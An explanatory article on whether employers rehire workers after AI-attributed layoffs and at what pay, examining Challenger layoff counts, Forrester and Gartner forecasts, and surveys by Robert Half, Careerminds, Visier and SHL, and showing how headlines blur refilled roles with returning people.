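# Rehiring after AI layoffs, and whether the returning workers are paid less

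## AI layoffs and the ways a cut job can come back

An AI layoff usually means a job cut that an employer explains at least partly by artificial intelligence. US employers have announced more than 214,000 such cuts since 2023, and some companies have since gone back to human staff. In August 2026, two technology news sites covered this reversal. The headline of The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* also said that employers were "paying them less to come back", a claim that rests on a forecast by the research firm Forrester. TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans* was an opinion column about Meta, which had called off planned layoffs. Together, the stories raise the question of whether workers are paid less when they return to jobs that AI failed to do.

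Answering it takes a fair idea of what these layoffs were in the first place, and some care about the word "back".

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. The term covers both an insurer whose software now reads claim forms and a manufacturer that mentions AI in a press release but changes nothing in its factory. British, Australian and European law uses a narrower term, redundancy, for a dismissal made because the employer no longer needs the job. In parts of Europe, employers must also inform and consult a works council, a body of elected employee representatives, before making certain decisions of this kind.

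### Counting the layoffs

American newspapers usually take their layoff figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm collects job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It added AI to the list of reasons in 2023. The firm's *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) reports 1,206,374 announced cuts in 2025. Employers cited AI for 54,836 of them, or about 4.5%. AI ranked sixth among the reasons, well behind cost-cutting at 81,392.

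Employers cited AI in 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025 and roughly 21% of all announced cuts. This total adds the 121,401 cuts through October that Hong (2026) reported for Fortune in *'AI rebounding'* to the 20,992 November cuts in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

AI's share of job cuts jumped from 4.5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 partly because a large group of non-AI cuts was not repeated. Challenger attributed 293,753 of the 2025 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and nothing on that scale happened in 2026. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been about 6%, so most of the rise remains.

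The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142 job cuts in December 2025 and 38,579 in May 2026. AI was the leading reason for cuts that May, according to a summary of the Challenger data by CME Group, the exchange operator. In October the figure was down to 1,265. May and November together account for about 42% of the 2026 total.

A few big announcements can do this, and they seem to have done so in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, more than any other industry. One of them, Procter & Gamble, aims to employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030 and gave AI as one of the reasons, *Human Resources Director* reported. Challenger sometimes assigns cuts to the state where a company has its headquarters, and Procter & Gamble is based in Cincinnati. Ohio topped the state list with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld,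 2026, *Challenger Report*). It is a fair guess, then, that a large part of November's AI figure comes from Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years.

Challenger's count runs too high mainly because it records cuts that employers intend to make. CME Group warns that the data do not separate near-term layoffs from distant ones, or dismissals from attrition, where people leave of their own accord and the employer does not replace them. The total can also include vacancies that a company decides not to fill. Challenger notes that some of the people in its count will take early retirement or other special terms to leave. A planned cut that never happens, or that only closes an empty post, leaves no worker to rehire and no lost wage to measure. Any estimate of how many AI layoffs employers "reverse" has the same problem if it uses announced cuts as its base.

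The count also misses some AI layoffs. It leaves out jobs that an employer cuts in small batches over a long period, which is how a cautious company might well replace a support team. It also depends on what employers choose to disclose. For 2025, Challenger listed 21,918 cuts with no reason given and 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which is separate from its AI category. If AI caused all of the cuts in the second group, the 2025 AI figure would rise by more than a third, to about 75,000.

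In the tables, the job cuts listed by reason for 2025 add up exactly to the annual total, so each job appears under a single heading. But employers often have several reasons at once. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the technology industry in 2025 that the rush into AI had come together with a decade of over-hiring. When a company has both reasons, the heading for each job depends on which one the company chose to emphasise.

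The tables are even weaker on offshoring (moving work to staff or contractors in a country where pay is lower). Of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025, Challenger recorded 20 under international relocation. Employers presumably moved more jobs abroad than that, but they seldom announce offshoring as the reason for a layoff, so a job supposedly lost to AI that later reappears in another country will be counted only as an AI cut. Challenger also does not track jobs after the announcement. It publishes employers' hiring plans, which totaled 678,188 jobs from January to November 2026, but about 72% of those are seasonal, and the firm does not match them to earlier cuts.

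The 142,393 AI cuts announced in eleven months come to about 3,000 a week. In one week around the start of December, 181,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefit, the lowest weekly figure since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The unemployment rate was 4%. Even if every announced AI cut had led to a dismissal and a claim, AI cuts would make up a percent or two of new claims. They still matter to the people concerned and to particular occupations. But rehiring after AI layoffs is unlikely to be visible in national wage or employment totals, so the evidence has to come from surveys, payroll records and individual companies.

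### AI washing

Challenger records the reason employers give for job cuts, so its count is accurate only if they give the real one. AI washing is the practice of blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, such as cost. It appeals to companies because blaming AI makes them sound modern, while blaming weak sales or their own over-hiring makes them sound badly run.

The most often cited figure on this point comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner, which stated in a January 2026 list of workplace trends that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI increasing employees' productivity (Gartner, 2026). Gartner said that chief executives were cutting staff in expectation of returns that had not arrived and might never arrive, and that some organisations would have to rehire for the roles they had cut.

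Gartner's 1% is a share of all layoffs, whatever their cause, so it does not mean that 99% of AI-attributed layoffs were a pretence. It covers six months in which AI tools were much weaker than they are now, and Gartner published it in a press release that does not describe the sample or method. The figure does support the modest conclusion that in early 2025 very few employers, in America or elsewhere, were laying people off because AI had already made the remaining staff more productive.

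Other observers later reached much the same view from different material. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data did not support talk of AI replacing workers en masse. By the article's rough test for a single company, a plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns or the skills it builds looks a lot like ordinary cost-cutting. That seems right as a first check, though a company can sincerely specify the work and still be wrong about what the software can do.

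Gartner's statement describes sincere error at least as much as it describes AI washing, and the two lead to different outcomes. If a company truly believed that a chatbot could handle its customer calls and was wrong, it still needs people to answer them. It may badly want the workers who already know how, and those workers are then in a decent position to bargain. If the company wanted a smaller wage bill and said "AI" because it sounded better, it still needs the calls answered, but the obvious next step is to hire someone cheaper. A third possibility is that demand had fallen and the work really has gone, in which case no one comes back on any terms. An outsider who sees only the layoff announcement cannot tell which of these happened.

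### Four ways back

A rehire is someone who returns to the employer that laid them off, whether or not they do the same work. A role is refilled when the employer gives the same or similar work to a human again, even under a new job title. Many refilled roles go to someone other than the person who was laid off. Personnel specialists use the broader term "boomerang employee" for anyone who returns to a former employer, including people who resigned for a better offer. Good pay among boomerang employees can therefore reveal little about the pay of people who were laid off.

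A cut job can come back in four main ways. The employer can rehire the same person on the old terms, rehire them on worse terms, hire somebody else locally, or give the work to someone offshore or on contract. Headlines tend not to distinguish between these outcomes, even though the differences matter.

Dana settles billing disputes for a utility in Ohio. Dana earns $52,000 a year, and benefits cost the employer another $13,000. In March the utility cuts the job and names AI as the reason. By November many customers have complained about the chatbot, and the utility wants a human to do the work.

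| How the work comes back | What the job now pays | Did Dana take a pay cut on returning? | Yearly cost to the utility (was $65,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, old terms | $52,000 plus benefits | No | $65,000 |
| Dana, worse terms | $44,000 plus benefits | Yes, 15% | $57,000 |
| A new local hire | $46,000 plus benefits | Dana did not return | $59,000 |
| An agent abroad, through a supplier | $14,000 to the agent | Dana did not return | $24,000 to the supplier |

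The work comes back cheaper in three of the four rows, but a returning worker earns less than before in only one of them. The Next Web's headline describes that case. Showing that it is common would require comparing the same people's pay before the layoff and after rehiring.

Even if Dana is rehired on the old terms, Dana has lost eight months' wages, about $34,700 not counting any severance or unemployment benefit, so "no pay cut" refers only to the rate of pay. Worse terms can leave the salary unchanged. If the utility offered Dana the same $52,000 on a twelve-month contract without benefits, the package would shrink by a fifth, but a survey that asked only about salary would record no change.

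With the local hire, the utility saves $6,000, but no individual has necessarily taken a pay cut. The new hire may have earned $40,000 in their last job and be delighted. Dana may be earning more somewhere else, or may be out of work. The agent abroad may also earn a good wage by local standards. In both cases the job pays less than it did, but a different person now holds it.

Contract work can also pay more than employment. A local contractor who charged the utility $35 an hour for 2,000 hours would bill $70,000, more than Dana's salary and benefits combined. But the contractor would have to buy health insurance out of that and could lose the work at short notice. An employer in a hurry might gladly pay that rate for a few months.

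The same confusion affects the surveys. Hong reports results from SHL and Robert Half side by side as signs of one trend, but SHL asked about people and Robert Half asked about roles. SHL, a firm that sells talent assessments, asked workers whether an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return, so workers who declined could also answer yes. Robert Half, a staffing company, asked hiring managers whether they had reinstated the same or similar roles after cutting positions because of AI. A manager at Dana's utility could truthfully answer yes to that question in all four rows of the table, including the two in which Dana never heard from the company again.

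## The forecast behind the headline

The claim that employers pay returning workers less began as a prediction. Forrester sells research and advice to company executives and publishes annual forecasts. In autumn 2025, it shared three of its five workplace forecasts for 2026 in a public blog post, *Predictions 2026*. One was that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be "quietly reversed, with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages".

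### How the wording changed

By August 2026 this had become a headline in The Next Web (TNW) about employers "quietly rehiring the people AI replaced". The headline presents Forrester's forecast about jobs as something employers are already doing with the people who lost them, and it omits the chance that the jobs would go abroad.

TNW is more careful in the article than in the headline, writing that Forrester "expects" the reversal. But it also changes "lower wages" to "significantly lower wages". The word "significantly" is not in Forrester's blog post or in the passages journalists have quoted from the full report, which only clients can read.

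The rest of the article has no evidence on pay. TNW cites two polls about workers' fear of AI, new European rules on employers consulting their staff, and three companies with gentler practices, including a syrup maker that has gone 103 years without a layoff. It names no employer that rehired anyone for less, and it gives no wages from before or after a layoff.

Other outlets had already overstated the forecast in similar ways. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* had the words "enterprises are rehiring" in its headline, but the article was about what Forrester expected in 2026. The Register's headline was "Half quietly rehired at lower pay", as preserved in *AI layoffs to backfire*, an excerpt on the aggregator Briefly. The text below it was also milder, with organisations expected to rehire "roles", often offshore or at a lower salary. In June 2026 TechSpot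 reported a Forrester prediction that most companies would switch to cheaper offshore labour. Forrester's public wording gives no share of companies and treats offshoring as one of two possibilities.

Forrester did some of this itself. In a January 2026 press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, it changed "half" to "over half" without giving new data to explain the increase, and it did not mention lower wages or offshoring. It also wrote that its predictions "reveal" that companies will reverse these layoffs, which makes a forecast sound like a finding.

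### Jobs or people

ITPro quotes extensively from the client report, in which Forrester expects companies to "rehire terminated roles" and much of the work to go to "lower-wage human workers, offshore or at lower salary". The first phrase may well have led reporters to think that the laid-off staff would return, but the extracts are about the people who will do the work next, whether they are former staff or new workers.

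Forrester's forecast would come true in any of the three cases where Dana's billing job at the Ohio utility comes back cheaper. In two of those cases, someone other than Dana does the job.

So the forecast is compatible with the headline but gives it very little support. The "half" is a share of layoffs. In the quoted wording on pay, Forrester refers only to "much of this work" and does not divide that work between offshore staff, new local staff and returning employees. The forecast could therefore be right even if pay cuts for returning workers were rare.

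### Ghost workers

Forrester's forecast of cheaper staff starts with its belief that executives too often cut jobs because of what AI may be able to do later. In the January release, Forrester adds that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature, tested application ready to take over. Those companies still need somebody to do the work after the staff have gone.

By then the company has presumably promised savings, and it may have told customers or shareholders that AI now does the job. Going back to the old wage bill would be embarrassing and expensive. Forrester therefore expects employers to hire low-cost people, whom it calls "ghost workers", "under the guise of AI".

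Its example is Amazon's checkout-free shops, where customers pick up goods and leave. According to ITPro's summary, the technology turned out to depend largely on remote workers in India. Amazon disputed that description in 2024, saying the workers mostly labelled shopping data to improve the software, did not watch shoppers live, and checked purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software's result was uncertain.

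Amazon and Forrester both say that people in India did some of the work, but they disagree about how much. The amount matters for Forrester's argument because Forrester's ghost workers are people who do the job that the software was supposed to do. Staff who train a system and settle its doubtful cases, by contrast, are an ordinary part of running one, and a company should need fewer of them per sale as the software improves.

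The shops are also a poor match for a layoff, because nobody in the example loses a job and then gets it back for less money. Amazon's example illustrates how a company can put cheap human labour behind a service that its customers think is automatic, but it isn't evidence that companies do the same after dismissing their own staff, let alone in anything like half of cases.

The argument is most convincing for work that a new person can learn quickly and do from anywhere, such as answering routine questions by text. A supplier abroad could probably take over Dana's simpler billing queries within weeks, but a chatbot also handles those queries best. The work that comes back to humans is likely to be what the software couldn't do. For a utility, that might mean disputes that only someone familiar with its accounts and systems can resolve. Such people are harder to hire at low wages. Forrester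 may therefore be too confident about wages, even if it is right that the work returns.

### The 55% figure

TNW's article also says that 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI, which sounds like a finding about the present. ITPro describes the same Forrester figure more precisely, as 55% of the companies that had cut staff in favour of automation, so it excludes employers that never made such cuts.

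An older survey contains the same number. In February and March 2025, the research firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in eight countries, including the US, the UK and Australia. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, commissioned the survey. In Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), 39% of the leaders said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55% admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is roughly 250 people, or 21% of everyone surveyed.

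It is not clear whether Forrester took its figure from Orgvue. The number is the same, it describes the same kind of employer, and Orgvue published it about half a year before Forrester's predictions came out. On the other hand, Forrester runs surveys of its own, and ITPro treats the two as separate pieces of research, bringing in Orgvue as further evidence of regret. If Forrester did borrow the number, ITPro was using one survey to confirm itself. (ITPro also describes the 39% as a share of UK business leaders, whereas Orgvue gives it for all eight countries.)

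Even if the source is the same, "regret" overstates Orgvue's result. A manager who cuts 100 jobs and later decides that 15 of them should have stayed may readily admit to making wrong decisions about redundancies, while remaining happy with the other 85 cuts. Another manager may think that the number was right but the wrong people went, or that the cuts came six months too early. Orgvue's 55% includes both of them along with managers who would reverse all the cuts. Managers who admit an error also don't necessarily plan to rehire anyone, and their admission doesn't show what a returning worker would earn.

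The figure is also old. Orgvue's respondents were looking back from early 2025, and Forrester published its predictions that autumn. About two-thirds of the AI job cuts that Challenger has counted in the United States since 2023 came in 2026. Employers may regret those cuts more than the earlier ones because they made so many, or less because the tools have improved, but we can't tell which from a 2025 percentage.

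Orgvue sells software that maps jobs and skills, and a company that believes it cut the wrong jobs is a likely customer. This commercial interest is no reason to think that the respondents gave false answers, but it may help explain why the title uses the broadest version of the result, about what "businesses" admit, although only 39% of the leaders had made AI redundancies.

### Gartner's forecasts

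Gartner, Forrester's larger competitor, has made two predictions about AI layoffs. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would hire people for similar work under different job titles. The text of the release covers any company that attributed "headcount reduction" to AI, but the title limits the prediction to customer service. The analysts Gartner quotes also work in its customer service practice, so the narrower reading is probably right.

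Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* presents Gartner's and Forrester's forecasts as similar conclusions. Both contain the word "half", but Gartner was counting companies and Forrester was counting layoffs. If ten companies each cut 100 service agents and five of them later hire ten people each, Gartner's forecast has come true with 50 of the 1,000 jobs restored, or 5%. For Forrester's forecast to come true, 500 would have to be restored.

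Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* reports a Gartner forecast about companies, but its title presents it as a forecast about job cuts. The article also says the companies will hire back the agents they replaced. Gartner predicted only that they would hire staff for similar functions, and its release does not mention what those staff would earn.

Gartner published the forecast with an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders. Only 20% of them, about 64, had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most reported steady headcount while serving more customers. If each leader represented a different company, the forecast would mean about 32 companies in the sample rehiring, while more than 250 had made no AI-related cuts to reverse.

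Gartner's reasoning also contains some tension. Kathy Ross, one of its analysts, said that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent workforce reductions. Her colleague Emily Potosky said that AI was not mature enough to replace the expertise and judgment of human agents. But jobs that a company cut because business was slow won't come back just because its chatbot is weak. Potosky's point applies best to companies that gave the work to software, which are a minority by Gartner's own account.

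Gartner also made the forecast, circulated in October 2026, that 30% of displaced employees will return. In a release for heads of information technology on 9 September, Gartner (2026) first predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off and replaced with AI, "often at a significantly higher cost". On 28 October, Gartner (2026) reissued the prediction for personnel managers, without the word "significantly". In the new title, Gartner added that the rehiring would happen if organisations did not overhaul their workforce planning.

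The condition fits what Gartner is selling. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the Gartner analyst Caitlyn McDonough as saying that many organisations decide how many people to dismiss before they know what the work requires. Gartner proposes a five-phase planning framework as the remedy. McDonough's diagnosis may well be correct, and it agrees with Forrester's. But Gartner has not published how it arrived at 30%, and if employers rehire fewer people than that, Gartner can say that the employers planned better.

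Gartner's "higher cost" and Forrester's "lower wages" can both be true because they measure different things. In its September release, Gartner attributes the higher cost to competition for scarce workers, which makes recruitment, training and onboarding more expensive. The employer pays for these on top of wages. If Dana returned for $44,000 plus benefits, the utility would pay $57,000 a year. A recruiter and retraining would add $12,000, bringing the first-year cost to $69,000. That is $4,000 more than before the layoff, even though Dana would be earning 15% less.

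That outcome is possible, but it doesn't fit well with Gartner's reasoning, because workers who are scarce enough to be expensive to recruit can usually ask for better pay too. The firms mainly disagree about bargaining power. Forrester expects employers to have cheaper workers available, while Gartner expects them to compete for workers they should have kept.

Both could be right about different jobs. For someone returning to the same employer, though, Gartner's account seems more plausible, because an employer that only wanted cheap labour could hire someone new. The returning employee may still accept lower pay after a long time out of work.

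| Forecast | What it counts | Share | Due | Pay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, autumn 2025 | AI-attributed layoffs that employers reverse | Half | 2026 | Jobs return offshore or at lower wages |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Companies that cut service staff because of AI and hire again | Half | 2027 | No prediction |
| Gartner, September 2026 | Employees replaced by AI whom employers need to rehire | 30% | 2029 | Often a significantly higher cost to the employer |

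Of the three, only the 30% forecast is worded as a claim about the same people coming back. It also has the most conservative numbers and the longest time frame.

### Whether the forecast came true

Forrester's prediction was for 2026, which is nearly over. By 21 October the firm had published a German-language release for the next year, *Forresters Prognosen zu Technologie und Sicherheit für das Jahr 2027* (2026), with a headline prediction that AI will account for 20% of all business spending on technology. IBM offers its customers another report from Forrester's 2027 set. IBM's *Predictions 2027* (2026) lists the report's five subjects as spending, governance, model economics, platform architecture and enterprise context. The list doesn't include layoffs or rehiring, which would fit more naturally in a report on the future of work. It is unclear whether Forrester has scored or revised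 its layoff forecast.

The forecast would be hard to score properly. US employers cited AI in about 197,000 announced job cuts from January 2025 to November 2026. To reverse half of those, employers would have to refill nearly 99,000 jobs, and someone would have to match each new position to an old one, sometimes under another title or in another country. Forrester also predicted that employers would reverse the layoffs "quietly", so a lack of announcements wouldn't show whether the forecast was right. Surveys that ask employers whether they have refilled the jobs can get around part of this problem.

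## How often cut jobs come back

No official body counts reversed AI layoffs, and The Washington Times (2026) noted in March that there is no reliable national count because employers usually make these cuts as part of a wider restructuring. The figures in circulation come from four companies that sell services to employers. They range from about 5% to more than two-thirds, mainly because some of the companies counted roles and others counted people.

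### Employers that refilled a role

Robert Half uses the simplest measure, the share of employers that reversed any of their cuts. Its midyear research, *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026), draws on an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers. Hong reports that 32% of managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles.

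Of the managers in Robert Half's survey who reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, 39% cited relationship management, 39% cited increased business demand, and 38% said the work needed more human oversight than they had expected. Unlike the other reasons, increased demand is weak evidence about whether the AI worked. If Dana's utility gained 50,000 customers, it might reopen billing jobs even though its chatbot had done everything the supplier promised.

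Robert Half has described the result in two ways. Its *Navigating the AI era* gives the 32% as a share of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI". *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions and later added them back, which, read literally, is a share of all employers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) repeated the second version in August. If both were right, 30% of all employers would equal 32% of those that cut positions, so about 94% of employers would have cut positions after adopting AI. That is very hard to believe, particularly as 54% of the managers Robert Half surveyed expected AI to increase their organisation's headcount over the next two years.

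The narrower version is almost certainly the right one, and it gives a much smaller number. In Orgvue's 2025 survey, 39% of leaders had made AI-related redundancies. If the same share of Robert Half's employers had done so, 32% of them would be about one employer in eight. (Robert Half's own phrase is also "after implementing AI", whereas Hong has "because of AI". An employer can adopt AI in March and cut jobs in June for some other reason.)

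TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reported earlier that 29% of surveyed companies had rehired employees for exactly the roles they had eliminated. The rate was 44% in finance, 35% in human resources and 32% in technology. The difference between 29% and the later overall figure of 32% may not be a rise over a few months. Both figures come from a Robert Half survey of 2,000 hiring managers, with nearly identical reasons, so they may well be different breakdowns of the same data. The three-point gap could also come entirely from the wording, because "exactly the same roles" is a stricter test than "the same or similar roles".

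Robert Half's Canadian result is close to the American one. In its survey of 1,365 hiring managers, 34% of those who had eliminated positions after implementing AI had since added back the same or very similar roles, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. The managers' top two reasons, at 38% each, were a greater need for human oversight and increased demand. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists all eight reasons, the least common of which was burnout among the remaining staff, at 33%.

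Those eight percentages add up to 289, so the average manager chose almost three reasons. Even if all 1,365 managers had cut roles, only about 460 would have reinstated any, so the five-point gap between the most and least common reasons could easily be chance. The Canadian list is better evidence that managers had several problems at once than that any one problem mattered most.

A refilled role may also differ a good deal from the old one. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half, told Human Resources Director that employers may be creating broader or more strategic jobs, often with more emphasis on AI skills. An employer that lays off a clerk and later hires an analyst to check the software's output could plausibly call the new job "similar".

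The biggest limitation of the 32% figure is that it includes employers that brought back only one role. Suppose a company cuts eight jobs and each has a 5% chance of coming back, independently of the others. The chance that at least one returns is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With twenty cuts, it is 64%. A company that reverses one cut is more likely to reverse others, so the actual chance of at least one return would be lower at the same 5% rate. Still, a third of employers could reinstate a role while the great majority of the jobs stayed cut.

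Robert Half earns money when employers fill vacancies, so it benefits from the idea that companies will again need the staff they cut. *Navigating the AI era* also describes how staffing firms can help with AI-related hiring. I wouldn't dismiss the survey for that reason, since two-thirds of the relevant managers had not reinstated any jobs, and a higher rate of reinstatement would have suited a recruiter better.

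### How many of the roles returned

Careerminds asked the more useful question of what share of the eliminated roles an employer had filled again. Like Challenger, the company sells outplacement services, and it also sells workforce-planning software. It surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, over three days in February 2026, according to a method note reproduced by Innovative Human Capital. More than three-quarters said their organisation had laid people off because of AI or similar technology.

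Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had already refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The remaining 31.7% had refilled fewer than a quarter, or none.

Assuming every organisation cut the same number of jobs, these bands imply that roughly 26% to 60% of the roles came back, depending on where each organisation fell within its band. Using the midpoint of each band gives 43%. A few weeks into 2026, this midpoint estimate was already close to Forrester's forecast of half.

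This is difficult to reconcile with Robert Half's survey, in which only 32% of managers reported reinstating any roles. At least 68% of Careerminds' organisations had refilled a quarter or more of theirs. The difference may be partly due to who answered, since a human resources department sees vacancies across the whole company, whereas a hiring manager may know about only one team. If each manager had lost a single role and answered only for that role, the 32% would be a share of roles and would fall within the range of 26% to 60%. But the managers were supposed to answer for their organisations, so this can't be the full explanation.

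Careerminds' figure is probably the less reliable of the two. Three-quarters of employers reported layoffs caused by technology, which seems very high when Challenger could attribute only about 4.5% of announced US cuts to AI. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first counts employers and the second counts job cuts. A company that dismissed 200 people and replaced one of them with software could count in the three-quarters. Still, many of Careerminds' respondents may have been thinking of ordinary restructurings that were followed by some ordinary rehiring.

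Careerminds reports that 52.1% of organisations rehired within six months and "a further 17.8%" within three, which together make about 70%. Only 2.1% waited more than a year, and they must have been thinking of older layoffs, because everyone in the survey had made layoffs within the past year. Slow reversals of those recent layoffs had mostly not had time to happen. An employer that cut jobs in December 2025, for example, had at most about two months to refill them before the survey. The survey can support the claim that many reversals were quick, but it can't establish that they usually are. For the same reason, the share of roles refilled could have grown since.

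Careerminds put these results under a heading about organisations rehiring "laid-off employees", but the figures are about roles. An employer that refilled its roles entirely with new people would have given the same answer. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* then reported that two in three employers were "already rehiring laid off staff".

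### Whether the cuts saved money

In the Careerminds survey, 30.9% of organisations said that bringing the roles back had cost more than the cuts saved. Another 42.4% broke even, and 26.7% saved money overall.

Careerminds presents these numbers under a heading that 75% of organisations found AI redundancies "cost more than they saved". The correct figure is 30.9%. Careerminds seems to have added the organisations that broke even, which gives 73.3%, and then rounded up. It would have been accurate to write that nearly three-quarters saved nothing overall. That is still an unimpressive result for a policy meant to save money, but more than two-thirds of the organisations at least broke even.

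It is also unclear what the respondents included. Dana's utility stops paying $65,000 a year in March and starts again in November, so it saves about $43,000, or $31,000 after spending $12,000 on a recruiter and retraining. Whether it saved money overall also depends on the severance pay, the price of the chatbot and the customers who left in the meantime. A human resources manager would know the severance pay, might know the chatbot's price and could probably only guess at the effect of losing customers. Careerminds says that its figures exclude lost productivity and morale. Counting those could turn some of the break-even cases into losses, though the employer might have had the same losses after any layoff.

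Respondents were less negative about the technology than the headings suggest. About 66% said automation had successfully replaced some but not all of the roles, and 21.4% said it had replaced them fully without operational problems. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. However, more than half found that the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. An employer with that experience would sensibly refill only some of the jobs, which roughly matches Careerminds' bands.

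Gartner surveyed 350 executives at businesses with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80% of those who had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns.

Gartner's result fits better with employers cutting jobs before AI had proved itself than after. If they had waited, the companies with high returns should have cut more often. Nita Chhinzer, who teaches human resources management at the University of Guelph, described these in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) as proactive cuts "where the financial savings hadn't happened yet". Suppose half of 100 companies get good returns from AI and half get poor ones. At Gartner's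 rate, about 40 in each half would cut staff. The 40 with poor returns would have fewer people and no software that makes up for them, so they would be the most likely to need someone back.

But Gartner did not ask whether these companies hired anyone. Some may have been cutting costs anyway, and might not refill those jobs even if the AI performs badly.

The 80% is also a share of companies, and their cuts may have been small. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, called them "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which 44% of 750 chief financial officers surveyed planned some AI-related job cuts. The researchers estimated that these plans would amount to 0.4% of jobs across the whole economy, or about 502,000 in 2026.

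### People who return to the same employer

The important number for the pay claim is how many people return to the employer that laid them off. Visier, which sells workforce analytics software, has the best evidence because it used employers' records rather than anyone's memory or opinion. It examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world and found that the companies eventually rehired about 5.3% of the employees they laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*.

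That rate covers layoffs of every kind. It had been fairly stable since 2018, several years before companies began to blame chatbots for job cuts, and had recently risen a little. Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that it was hard to tell what caused the rise. A rate that barely moved while AI spread through offices is weak evidence for or against a link to AI, though the title of the Axios article ties the finding to AI layoffs. TechSpot later described the same data as showing a "recent steady rise", which is a stronger claim than Derler's.

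Visier's analysis dates from November 2025, before most of the AI cuts in Challenger's count. The companies it covered were also large, averaging nearly 17,000 employees. A large company has more openings for former employees, but the owner of a small one is more likely to call someone they remember, so it isn't clear whether studying large companies made the result higher or lower.

A single layoff can produce both Visier's 5.3% and Careerminds' figures, although they look contradictory. Suppose a utility cuts the jobs of 100 billing staff. A year later, it has reopened 40 of the jobs. It contacts 12 of the former staff and five accept, so 5% of those who lost their jobs have returned.

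| What a researcher counts | Result for the utility |
|---|---|
| Employers that refilled any role | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Roles refilled | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Laid-off people asked back | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Laid-off people rehired | 5 of 100, or 5% |

The share of people rehired equals the share of roles refilled multiplied by the share of refilled roles that go to former staff. At the utility, that is 40% times one in eight, or 5%. If 43% of roles came back, as the midpoints of Careerminds' bands imply, and Visier's rehire rate applied to the same layoffs, about one refilled role in eight would go to someone the employer had laid off. With Careerminds' lowest figure of 26%, it would be one in five. Both calculations combine data from different employers and different kinds of layoff, so the exact fractions are unreliable. But unless hardly any roles come back, most refilled roles must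 go to people the employer had not laid off.

Ordinary reasons can keep a laid-off worker from being rehired. Many people find other work within a few months, and some move away or retire. The employer may have redesigned the job or sent it abroad. The manager who knew that a worker was good at settling disputes may have been laid off too.

The rehire rate could be higher after AI layoffs than after other layoffs, because an employer that overestimated its software still needs the work done. It could also be lower, if employers are embarrassed to take the same people back. Visier's data can't show which is true without a separate rate for layoffs that the employer attributed to AI.

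### One American worker in five

An SHL survey seems to contradict all of this, since 19.1% of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them to return.

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that the research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online for SHL in June and July 2026. The sample was 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. The figure was 13% in the United Kingdom and 16% across both countries. Among workers aged 18 to 24, it was 24%.

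According to the headline of Hong's Fortune article, nearly 20% of US workers "replaced by AI" are being asked back, which implies that about four in five are not. In the text, Hong correctly gives SHL's 19.1% figure as a share of all American respondents. The headline and the text could both be true only if AI had replaced every respondent. SHL's result doesn't give the share of displaced workers who were asked back, because calculating it requires knowing how many respondents had been displaced. If a quarter of them had lost a job to AI, for example, then 76% of those people were asked back.

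Canadian HR Reporter changed the survey finding in a different way. It wrote that 24% of younger workers "have been rebounded" and that SHL defines rebounding as going back to the same job, but the respondents had reported only that they were invited back.

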